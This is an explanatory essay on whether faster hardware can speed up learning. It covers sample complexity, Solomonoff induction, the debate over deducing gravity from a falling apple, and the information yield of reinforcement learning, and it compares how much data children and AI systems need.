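# Does intelligence have a speed limit? Slow learning and what faster hardware can change

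## The argument that intelligence has a speed limit

Learning speed is how much skill an animal, person or machine gains per unit of time. A speed limit on learning would be a minimum number of examples or steps, or a minimum amount of time, that a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Whether such a limit exists matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence, because computer chips have become far faster over decades and some forecasters expect machine intelligence to speed up with them. Psychologists have asked a similar question about brains, and some writers ask it about whole industries.

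The case for a limit runs as follows:

1. Intelligence comes from learning. Nobody can simply write it into a machine.
2. Learning takes some minimum number of examples, and some minimum number of successive steps, each of which builds on the one before.
3. Faster hardware shortens each step but removes none.
4. So hardware alone cannot make learning anything but the same process run sooner.

OMN (2023) states this view most clearly, in *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*. OMN is the pen name of a computer scientist, formerly an AI researcher at Amazon and Google Brain, who posted the essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay argues against the idea that a mind could be so clever that it needs almost no evidence, and could arrive at general relativity after seeing three video frames of a falling apple, for example. OMN replies that inferences "have to be built, and they have to be built sequentially."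 A learner can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere. OMN strongly believes that people can build superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human one), but argues that nothing can reach that level quickly from scratch.

Parts of the argument are much older. In *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing thought that education would in practice be essential to producing a reasonably intelligent machine "within a reasonably short space of time", so he saw it as the quick route. The editors who introduced Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) wrote that even a so-called genius cannot escape the laws of information.

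### Examples and steps in a neural network

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which learn from examples in a series of steps. A neural network is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The usual teaching case, also used in 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, is a network that recognizes handwritten digits. It takes in the 784 brightness values of a 28 by 28 pixel image and outputs a guess at the digit.

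Training a neural network repeats a short loop, which indepth.dev's *How neural networks learn* describes. The network makes predictions on some examples, and a loss function turns the errors into a single number, the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. A calculation then finds which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, and each parameter moves slightly in that direction. Boston University's *NN I* compares this to looking for a valley while lost in foggy mountains.

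A walker in fog, who can see only the ground nearby, cannot plan the tenth stride before taking the ninth, because the slope underfoot depends on where the ninth one ended. Each turn of the loop is likewise a serial step, one that cannot start until the previous step has finished. Within a single turn, a thousand processors can each take a share of the examples at the same time and pool their results, which is parallel computing. Researchers measure the total work as compute, the number of arithmetic operations in FLOP (floating-point operations), which does not distinguish serial from parallel work. A run of a few huge steps and a run of many small ones can therefore use the same compute but take very different times.

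(One trap in the vocabulary: machine-learning researchers call the size of each adjustment the "learning rate". A high learning rate does not mean fast learning. Strides that are too long overshoot the valley.)

A language model learns in stages. In pretraining it works through a very large body of text, cut into tokens of about three quarters of an English word each, and learns to predict the next token. The important measure is its loss, or prediction error, on text it has not seen. Examples are easy to get at this stage because people have already written them. Reinforcement learning often comes afterwards. The model makes attempts at a task and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. It has to produce its own examples at this stage, and each attempt takes time.

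In 2023 OMN judged that the field's big bet on reinforcement learning had not succeeded, because systems that started from nothing had to learn each problem afresh. The essay also guessed, more accurately, that learning by trial and reward becomes much easier once a model has a base of knowledge from pretraining. By February 2026 the International AI Safety Report was attributing improvements increasingly to refinement after the initial training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. That fits OMN's larger point about prior knowledge, meaning everything that shapes a learner's guesses before it meets a task.

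### Many steps, or much time?

OMN's central argument is that discovering gravity requires some step-by-step process, so there must be a minimum number of steps. If a brilliant system seems to skip a few, either it already had the knowledge those steps would have supplied, or the steps were unnecessary and the true minimum was lower. Learning to multiply, for example, is a necessary step in learning to exponentiate.

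This claim is hard to dispute, partly because it is nearly true by definition, since any process that finishes has a smallest number of steps. How much the limit matters depends on how large that number is. OMN leaves the number open and allows that it may be quite small, but calls it reasonable to assume that it is large.

OMN uses the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, to show that an answer can be out of reach even when the data contains all the information needed to find it. Trying every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the universe will last, even on computers millions of times more powerful than the best supercomputers. OMN grants that discovering gravity is a different sort of problem. Trying every route is also unnecessary, since programs that exploit the structure of the map find provably shortest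 routes through thousands of cities. And the work of checking routes splits almost perfectly between machines, because each route can be checked independently. The example shows that a method can need a vast amount of computing, but the argument about speed needs a long chain of steps that must be done in order.

One reader asked OMN what "slow" was being compared with, and OMN agreed that there was no rigorous answer. Another brought up AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. As that reader understood it, AlphaZero could start from just the rules of chess or Go and reach superhuman play in an afternoon, which seemed "neither slow nor ungeneral". In a separate exchange about self-play, OMN said that several million games of Go count as a lot of processing. They do, but if millions of games fit into an afternoon, that much processing can be done quickly. We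 can infer little about how long learning must take from a minimum number of examples until we know how long each one takes.

A third reader argued that a limit can be real but so far above human performance that forecasts can't rely on it. There are theoretical limits on how fast anything can multiply numbers, for example, but this reader still would not bet on the whole of human civilization in a multiplication contest against a ZX81, a cheap home computer from 1981.

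### Faster and better

The conclusion that hardware only runs "the same process sooner" depends on a distinction between speed and quality. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) called a mind equivalent to a human one but much faster "weak superhumanity", and used "strong superhumanity" for something more than that. In the best-known illustration of the distinction, he imagined a dog's mind sped up enormously and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever amount to a human insight.

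The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definitions word for word. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", while a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". In a passage reproduced in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom describes a simulated brain running at ten thousand times the biological pace. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and a dropped teacup appears to it to take several hours to reach the carpet. Such a mind could think at length about one falling teacup, but if it needed to see ten thousand fall, it would still have to wait for people to drop them.

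More thinking about each observation can still improve a learner's decisions. Hutter (2012) argued in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that speeding up a learner and its surroundings by the same factor has no net effect if there is no outside clock. If only the learner speeds up, it receives less new information per unit of its own time but can reflect more on what it has observed, which should lead to better decisions. Hutter suspected that this improvement also has a ceiling, since there may be only so much to do with a limited amount of information.

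The dog example is also less conclusive than it looks. Vinge immediately added that a dog mind cleverly rewired and *then* run fast might be something different. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI*, Allsop (1998) objected to Bostrom's version of the example on the grounds that the molecules on the early Earth were certainly less intelligent than a dog, yet they went on to produce dogs and people. The outcome seems to depend on whether the process being sped up can change its own workings. A dog's brain can do little of that, while evolution and a research group that designs new ways of learning can do a lot. Bostrom's own view, as *Superintelligence 5* summarizes it for a reading group, was that speed and quality are directly suited to different tasks, but that either form could eventually produce the other.

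In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) used the "fast thinking dog" to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence, though he too expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. He wrote that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, and that it is not at all clear that a higher clock speed can bypass them. Whether it can depends on what happens during those years.

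### A formula for learning time

A simple formula separates the waiting from the computing:

**time to a skill = (examples needed × time to get one ÷ number gathered at once) + (serial steps × time per step)**

It assumes that the learner gathers and computes in turn. Where the two overlap, the total comes closer to whichever takes longer.

Suppose a robot needs 10,000 trials of 60 seconds each to master a movement. It runs them one at a time, and its computer spends 1 second updating the parameters after each. The trials take 600,000 seconds and the updates 10,000, for a total of about 7.06 days. A chip 1,000 times faster would cut the updates to 10 seconds in all and the total to about 6.94 days, saving less than three hours.

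Go back to the old chip and put 1,000 identical robots to work instead. The trials now take 600 seconds, and the whole job is over in just under three hours, nearly all of it computing. At that point the fast chip, almost useless before, would cut the job to about ten minutes. (This flatters the robots. It assumes that a thousand simultaneous trials teach as much as a thousand successive ones, which fails when a good trial depends on the lessons of the last.)

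Hardware directly affects the time per step. It also speeds up the gathering of examples wherever a computer can generate them, because a faster chip finishes a simulated game of Go sooner and more chips play more games at once. It does not directly change the 60 seconds that a physical trial takes, or the two counts in the formula, which are how many examples the learner needs and how many steps must follow one another. Whether hardware can reduce those counts indirectly, say by allowing more computing on each example, is an open question. If it can, then faster hardware does remove steps, and the argument fails at its third premise. Researchers use the term "sample efficiency" for how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, which is the first of the two counts.

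### Is the brain slow, or careful?

In *Why is learning slow?*, the psychologist Richard Gregory (2007) raised much the same question about living learners. He asked whether the limits of physiology ("hardware") or a cognitive strategy ("software") sets the pace of learning. He leaned towards strategy. Animals can learn from a single trial when there is danger, so the machinery for quick learning exists. In other situations it may be better to learn slowly, because it takes many instances to establish that one thing goes with another, and more still when the world is noisier. If so, faster neurons would not help much, because noise in the evidence would determine how many examples a learner needs.

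Gregory proposed to test this by controlling the noise in a learner's surroundings, to see whether learning is faster in a simpler, more predictable world. He had tried it fifty years earlier with guppies, in a tank fitted with perforated metal sheets that made shifting patterns as the fish swam, but the guppies died.

Later work partly supports his idea. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) had 70 people choose repeatedly between two shapes that carried wins and losses of money. They varied the random noise in the amounts and how fast the underlying values drifted. An ideal learner gives each outcome more weight when the values are changing and less when the outcomes are noisy. The participants responded properly to drift but showed no consistent response to noise. A model of an ideal learner behaved much like them when its estimates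 of uncertainty were made less precise, and Pulcu and Browning concluded that people do adjust for noise but often mistake it for change. So caution looks like a real strategy that people carry out imprecisely. However, the experiment measured how much weight people gave each outcome, not how many trials they needed to master a task.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) counted how many trials thirsty mice needed to learn that a short tone was followed by a drop of sugar water. With 60 seconds between trials, the mice took 94 trials on average to show that they had learned the link, compared with about 9 when the gap was 600 seconds. Total training time was roughly an hour and a half in both cases, so having about ten times as many trials did not make the mice learn sooner. The pattern also held for gaps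 of 30 and 300 seconds, and learning scaled in the same way in a version with mild shocks.

The mice could learn from 9 trials when the gaps were longer, so their brains did not need 94. This supports Gregory's suspicion that the number of trials reflects a rule about how much to learn from each one. The rule may still be part of the physiology, because dopamine release in response to the tone, which preceded the change in behaviour, also appeared after about a tenth as many trials with the longer gaps. For these mice, the number of examples needed depended on the time taken to get each one, although the formula treats the two as independent. Supplying examples faster only raised the number required. An ordinary neural network has no such rule and makes the same adjustment for an example whether the previous one came a millisecond or a month earlier.

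## How much one example can teach

Suppose a coin is either fair or slightly bent, so that it lands heads 51% of the time, and the only way to find out which is to flip it. One flip helps very little, because heads is almost as likely either way. It takes about 27,000 flips to be right 95% of the time, whichever coin it is. In that many flips, a fair coin gives 13,500 heads on average and the bent one 13,770, while chance typically moves the count by about 80. A cut-off halfway between the two averages is therefore enough to tell the coins apart with that accuracy.

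The number of flips needed to tell a bent coin from a fair one grows as one over the square of the difference between their chances of landing heads. About 270 flips are enough if the bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, but it takes about 2.7 million if that figure is 50.1%. Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough can roughly halve these numbers on average. The only computation is counting heads, so a faster computer doesn't help.

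Information theory measures evidence in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The result of each flip of this coin carries almost exactly one bit, but only about 0.00007 bits of that is information about which coin it is.

Sometimes the necessary evidence is missing altogether, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, give the example of a patient who reports pain to a language model on a ten-point scale. Each number covers a range of severities, so two patients who need different treatment can type the same number. The model's best guess is the middle of the range, and the remaining error does not shrink with more training data or a larger model. Richer evidence, such as a photograph of the inflammation,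 might reduce it. This limit applies to every computer because of a theorem called the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source.

### The worst case

The coin problem has only two possible answers, but most learners have to choose among a great many rules. Theorists call the number of examples a learner needs the sample complexity. The standard bound on it depends on how flexible the set of rules is, as measured by the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. A straight line on a sheet of paper can split three well-placed points into any two groups, but it cannot do this for four points, however they are placed, so straight lines have a VC dimension of 3.

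Call the VC dimension d, the acceptable error rate ε and the acceptable chance of failing to reach it δ. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, gives the known lower bound for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100:

**examples needed ≥ the larger of (d − 1) / 32ε and ((1 − ε) / ε) × ln(1/δ)**

The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the flexibility of the rules, and it doubles when the allowed error rate is halved. For the digit images of 784 brightness values from the previous section, a learner could separate threes from all other digits with a flat boundary, the 784-dimensional counterpart of a straight line. Such boundaries have a VC dimension of 785, so the learner needs at least 2,450 labelled images to be 99% sure of an error rate of 1% or less. Hanneke also found a learning method that needs at most a constant multiple of the lower bound, so the formula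 correctly describes how the number of examples needed grows, up to a constant factor.

All of this holds in the worst case, meaning that no method can guarantee success with fewer examples for every possible true rule and every possible mix of examples. A proof in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) constructs a mix that makes learning slow. For a target error rate of 1%, 96% of the examples are the same uninformative point, and the rest are spread over d other points. The label of one of these points gives no clue to the label of another, so the learner can only find out about a rare point by seeing it, and it has to go through many useless examples first. The second part of the formula, which contains δ, holds even for a learner that receives its examples as quantum states.

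The formula also assumes that one of the available rules fits perfectly. If none does, the requirement can rise to about d/ε², with the same square as in the coin problem. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) studied the case where no rule fits but every input has one fixed correct answer. A learner that partly memorizes its examples can then bring the requirement back down to roughly 1/ε, provided that any two rules disagree on only a limited number of inputs. To prove that a learner cannot do much better, they label a large set of rare inputs by flipping slightly biased coins. They show that a learner that did well on the unseen inputs would reveal which way the coins lean, even though it had seen too few flips to determine this.

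The worst case is a poor guide to real data, though. Ben-David and colleagues point out that deep neural networks can fit their training examples almost perfectly even when the labels are random. Their VC dimension must therefore be roughly the size of the training set or larger, and for a 1% error rate the formula would require at least three times as many examples as the network had. Networks trained on real images often do well anyway, because similar images tend to have the same label. The theorem still holds, but we can't use it to work out how many examples a learner needs to master language or physics.

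### The best case

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a learner that assumes only that some computer program could generate all the data it receives. This learner, called Solomonoff induction, starts with every possible program and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It drops the programs whose output contradicts the data and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest.

Such a learner makes few mistakes. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the learner's world is K bits long, so that program starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. Whenever the vote gives a probability of one half or less to what happens next, at least half of the remaining weight disappears and the true program's share at least doubles. A share that starts at about 2⁻ᴷ can double only about K times before it reaches 100%, so the learner can make at most about K such mistakes, however long it watches.

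*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the exact result for a world without chance:

**sum over all predictions of (1 − probability given to what happened) ≤ K × ln 2**

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states that in a world without chance, the number of errors is of the order of the world's complexity. If a kilobyte were enough to describe such a world, the errors would total at most about 5,700. For worlds that involve chance, a similar bound holds for the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities.

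The bound limits the total error but not when the errors come. If the sky stays the same for a million nights and then changes, the learner has to wait for that night to learn of the change. No computer can run this learner exactly, either. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes that both Solomonoff's predictor and K, the length of the shortest program, are incomputable. A computer can approach the right value of K, but it can never be sure it has reached it, because some shorter program might still be running. Faster chips would improve the approximation but never make it exact.

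### Three frames of a falling apple

OMN set out to refute a claim from *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a code, and all of humanity tries to read it. The message comes in grids of about 4.2 million bits, ten years apart, and after three of them physicists have worked out much of the physics of the senders' world. Yudkowsky's moral was that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank that hypothesis below Newton's mechanics.

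Yudkowsky correctly stated that one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but even three uncompressed frames of 640 by 480 pixels contain about 22 million bits. One reader in the later debate guessed that general relativity takes less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits) to write down.

Those bits help only if they have something to do with gravity. In the 2023 essay *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal grants that the first few frames would teach a great deal, including that solid objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate. The amount learned from each frame then falls quickly, because each frame is so much like the one before.

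Newton's theory also says that all masses attract one another, and a webcam cannot show this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, which makes no difference to the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. What the camera does show is two apples falling side by side and ignoring each other. To explain this by attraction, the learner has to suppose that there is an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. (The spaceship is an awkward rival to rule out, since Einstein began from the idea that nobody inside one could tell the difference.)

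titotal had also played a trick on the reader. Both of the pictures in the essay, an apple and a patch of grass, were computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity.

On footage like this, Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same pixels, so the frames cannot change the odds the learner started with. Under Solomonoff's weighting, those odds depend on the length of each theory's description. If general relativity takes 50 bits more to write down than Newton's theory, it starts about a quadrillion times less likely and stays that way. One reader objected that general relativity may not be longer, because Einstein's equations are short for a mind familiar with curved geometry, and the difficulty of simulating them on a computer is a separate matter. titotal agreed that general relativity might be the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew,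 but three frames of an apple do not supply Maxwell's equations or the constancy of the speed of light.

Other readers pointed out that a full hypothesis also has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which by one account takes far more bits than describing the law of gravity. So K for a webcam's view of the world could be much larger than the length of the laws of physics suggests.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say he meant an ideal. One reader of OMN's essay took the apple to stand for what an impossibly powerful computer running Solomonoff induction might do. This reading fits much of the story, since Yudkowsky contrasts his fictional scientists with that ideal and says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that nobody will ever come close to it. But it doesn't fit his claim, soon after the apple, that our own civilization would think of general relativity if it had ten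 years to study each frame.

The claim is trivially true of the ideal learner, because Solomonoff's method considers every computable theory before the first frame arrives. Mathematicians could likewise write down Einstein's equations without seeing an apple, much as Riemann worked out the geometry before physics had a use for it. The frames would show that things speed up as they fall, but that is far from enough to single out general relativity.

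### Answers that are there but out of reach

Even when the data are enough to settle a question, finding the answer can take too long. OMN calls everything that follows from the data the "maximum inference", and suggests that real learners can reach only a small part of it. Faster computers help only a little. OMN gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Someone who tries every route on a computer 1,000 times faster can handle 22 cities in the time the old computer took for 20. With a cleverer exact method, whose work roughly doubles with each extra city, the same speed-up adds about ten cities. One reader replied that a nearly shortest route is often good enough, and OMN accepted the point.

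Ciphers are harder, because a nearly correct key is usually worthless. A few dozen letters of encrypted English are in principle enough to identify the key, since wrong keys turn the text into gibberish. But a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would take about ten trillion years to try them all. A machine 1,000 times faster would still take about ten billion years, most of the age of the universe.

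Suppose a panel has 1,000 switches and one lamp. The lamp is wired to a secret subset of the switches and lights up when an odd number of those switches are on. The learner sees random settings of the switches, along with whether the lamp is on for each setting, and has to find the subset. If the lamp is reliable, slightly more than 1,000 examples are enough, and a laptop can solve the resulting equations in moments.

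If the lamp gives the wrong reading one time in ten, each reading carries about 0.53 bits instead of one, so roughly twice as many examples are enough to determine the answer. But the computation becomes much harder, because solving the equations means combining them, and the errors accumulate. The learner could pick 1,000 readings and hope that they are all correct, but the chance of that is about 1 in 6 × 10⁴⁵. If the learner keeps trying new selections, a computer 1,000 times faster makes it possible to handle only about 65 more switches. Better methods have existed since 2000, but their running time still grows almost exponentially with the number of switches, and they need far more examples. Computer scientists call this problem learning parity with noise, and some ciphers rely on its difficulty.

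Ordinary information theory doesn't capture this kind of difficulty because it puts no limit on computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes measuring "epiplexity", the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. A photograph of an animal with its pixels shuffled contains a lot of information in the usual sense, but nothing to learn. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) also distinguishes delivered information from usable information, and expresses the gap as the number of answers a solver has to check.

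Limits of this second kind are less secure than limits in the data. OMN noted in 2023 that computer scientists have rarely proved them. The travelling salesman problem is thought to be hard because of a widely believed conjecture, P ≠ NP, and most ciphers are thought to be secure because people have long tried and failed to break them. Someone could still find a fast method for the noisy lamp, which would help far more than any new chip, but no method will tell the two coins apart in a hundred flips with a 5% error rate.

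### What a pass or a fail can teach

Language models get their information at very different rates in their two stages of training. In pretraining the right answer comes with every token. If the model gave that token a probability p, it carries −log₂ p bits, so a surprising token teaches more than an obvious one. In reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens and then find out only whether it passed. If it passes with probability p, the average information in that verdict is

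**−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits**

The average information in a pass/fail verdict is at most one bit, reached when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 1%, it is only about 0.08 bits, because nearly every verdict is a predictable failure.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared pretraining with reinforcement learning in a 2025 post, *bits per sample*. He multiplied the number of samples a model gets per unit of compute by the bits in each sample, and found that reinforcement learning provides far less of both for most of training. For example, an untrained model given the words "The sky is" in pretraining learns at once that the next word was "blue". In reinforcement learning, it would have to guess among some 100,000 tokens, and each time it would learn only that its guess was wrong. Patel's account also helps to explain why programs that play against themselves learn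 so well. An equally strong opponent keeps the win rate near 50%, so each game provides almost one bit of information.

The post's chart wrongly shows reinforcement learning giving more information than pretraining once the model passes more than half the time. A learner who is told the correct answer also knows whether its own guess was correct, so it gets at least as much information as one who is told only whether it was right. The chart compares the surprise of one correct answer with an average over passes and failures. A fair comparison would make reinforcement learning look even worse.

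In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much less information a model gets from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. A token can carry at most about 16 bits, but late in pretraining the model already predicts most text well, and Ord put the remaining information at about 3 bits per token. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition, so a pass-or-fail verdict gave it less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For long software tasks, Ord guessed a million tokens per attempt. He concluded that switching to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

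Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also uses OpenAI's published results to argue that reinforcement learning brings poor returns, since giving a model 100 times more compute while it answers improved it about as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data are thin. Even if the pattern is real, the few bits learned per attempt would not explain it by themselves. A method that is always 10,000 times less efficient needs 10,000 times more compute to reach any level of skill, but each further tenfold increase brings the same gain as it would with the more efficient method.

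The more basic objection is that a count of bits measures how much information arrives, whatever it is about. Each coin flip delivered a full bit, but only 0.00007 bits of it concerned the question. Ord raised this point against his own argument, noting that success at a task always matters to that task, while much internet text has very little value. He also stressed that his figures are upper limits, since a model may learn less than the signal allows.

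*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) takes the objection further. Reinforcement learning can turn a model that barely manages a task into one that does it almost perfectly within a few hundred to a few thousand steps, and sometimes produces large gains in ten. The essay's explanation, which it calls speculative, is that nearly all the bits in pretraining are about something other than the task, while the few in reinforcement learning are all about it. As evidence, it cites training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. This gives the model a signal on every token, as in pretraining, so it should work much better than reinforcement learning if bits per token determined how much a model improves. Yet the model improves less than it does with reinforcement learning, which gives it only one signal per attempt.

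Ten steps can also contain more information than they seem to. If each step pools 1,000 attempts at a pass rate near 50%, ten steps supply up to 10,000 bits. That may be plenty to strengthen habits the model already has, but it would not be enough to learn English. The same essay acknowledges that reinforcement learning cannot teach a language from scratch, because that takes too many bits. So the low bit count limits what a model can learn this way, but it is a bad predictor of how quickly the model improves at something it can almost do.

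Faster hardware lets a model make more attempts per hour, but each pass-or-fail result still provides at most one bit of information. Learning more from each attempt requires a more informative signal, such as partial credit. Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from partial credit. Patel thought that people learn mostly from what they notice along the way. An entrepreneur whose company fails, for example, learns from the years spent running it as well as from the failure itself.

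## How fast people and machines learn

By adulthood, people have heard and read about 200 million tokens of language, while the largest language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Dwarkesh Patel made this comparison in *The data black hole at the center of AI* in June 2026, assuming that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. He called the difference "close to a million fold".

The ratio is that large only at the top of his range. A model that trains on 10 trillion tokens sees 50,000 times as many as the person, and the ratio reaches a million at 200 trillion. Many companies keep the size of their training data secret, but Alibaba says it trained its open model Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, which makes the ratio 180,000.

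Estimates for people also vary by about a factor of ten. Some of the most careful come from BabyLM, a yearly contest in which researchers train language models on roughly as much text as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) puts children's exposure at 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. Patel's rate comes to nearly 12 million a year. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same earlier study as the BabyLM paper but estimates 100 million to a billion words by age 13. Qwen 3 had about 27,000 times as many words as even the highest of these estimates.

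In August 2026, news outlets reported that babies learn language far more efficiently than AI models, though no new experiment had prompted the reports. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) summarized a feature in *MIT Technology Review* based on interviews with several researchers. One of them, the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank, said that toddlers start to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words. He said that if you train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". The experimental evidence comes from BabyLM and from a study of babies' surroundings that Frank co-wrote.

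### A child's ration of words

In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, 31 teams trained models on at most 100 million words, more than half of them from transcribed or scripted speech. The main grammar test uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which contains a mistake, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The winning model chose correctly 85% of the time. Llama 2, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 84%. People score about three points higher than the best entries. A model the winning team trained on only 10 million words scored 80%.

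A neural network can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but with far more repetition. The winner went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, reading 45 billion words in all. The 2025 contest allowed only ten passes. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reported that some entries still matched a much larger Llama model on grammar but scored below people on tests of understanding. On a test of everyday knowledge about objects and people, they scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. A hundred million words seem to be enough for learning grammar but not for learning about the world, which children do mostly without words.

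The most popular idea among teams in both contests was to copy school by starting with easy sentences and moving on to harder ones, but it rarely helped. The results are mostly about English, although the 2026 contest has a multilingual track, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

Since children also see and touch what people talk about, a fairer test would give the model a child's view of the scene. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained models on 863 hours of video and speech recorded by cameras that babies wore on their heads. Two quite different kinds of model performed near chance at matching words and sentences to pictures. When the same kinds of model learned from a similar quantity of captioned photographs, they performed nearly as well as CLIP, a model trained on a vast number of images from the web.

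The main difference was how often the words described what was in view. A parent may be talking about lunch, for example, while the baby looks at the dog. Lin and colleagues measured how well the words matched the images on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the real pairs match no better than random ones. The captioned photographs scored 0.92 and the babies' videos scored 0.01.

The 863 hours of video, though, equal only about ten weeks of experience for a baby who is awake for twelve hours a day, and by the age of two a child has had roughly ten times as much. A child's full experience might therefore still be enough for these models, but their failure shows that they learn almost nothing from an amount of untidy experience that would have taught them a lot if it had been tidy.

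Babies can also influence the untidy experience they learn from. Caroline Rowland, a specialist in child language, argues in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* that children learn quickly because they seek out experiences, by crawling towards a new toy or pointing at whatever interests them. A model trained on video from a camera strapped to a baby's head learns from the results of the baby's choices but can't choose its own experiences.

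Mayer Martins and colleagues trained a language model to predict the next word on a corpus of 90 million words. They then trained it further by having it write 331,200 short stories, which a larger model rated for readability, coherence and creativity. After this second phase, which used only a million words of input, its stories earned higher ratings than those of a model that had continued next-word prediction until it had seen 500 million words. By this measure, storytelling improved the model more than another 410 million words of prediction did.

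The 410 million words, however, were repeat readings of the same 90 million, so the model probably learned less each time. The ratings also came from the same teacher the model had been trained to get high scores from, and that teacher had itself learned from a very large body of text. A model that had seen only 20 million words before it began telling stories learned to make them longer, but the teacher scored them at almost zero throughout. Feedback improved a skill the model already partly had, much as reinforcement learning does in larger models.

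### Drivers and StarCraft players

The gap looks just as large outside language. Patel points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. At 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, over 300,000 times as many, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its self-driving software on.

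The teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Even counting those years, Patel estimates that the two companies have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much experience as the teenager. This is about right for Tesla, whose ten billion miles take some 330 million hours to drive, or about 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours. Waymo's road miles take only about 70 times the teenager's waking hours, although the company also trains its system on billions of miles in simulation.

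Miles driven are a poor measure of how much driving data the companies needed, because most of the cars are on the road to carry passengers. The software also has to run on a small computer, which limits the size of its neural network, and smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same skill. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at most, while the largest language models are thought to have trillions.

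Practice is easier to count in computer games. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time, and a talented person can become competitive in well under a year. AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind, began by imitating 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play. Twelve versions of it then trained against one another. DeepMind's published rates imply about 13,300 years of play in total, or 1,100 years per version.

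All of this self-play took 44 days. AlphaStar needed thousands of times more experience than a person to reach the top rank of players, but it got there sooner. The same is true of text, where a model trained on 36 trillion tokens in three months processes 4.6 million every second. So machines can learn fast despite poor sample efficiency, as long as people have already written the examples or a computer can generate them.

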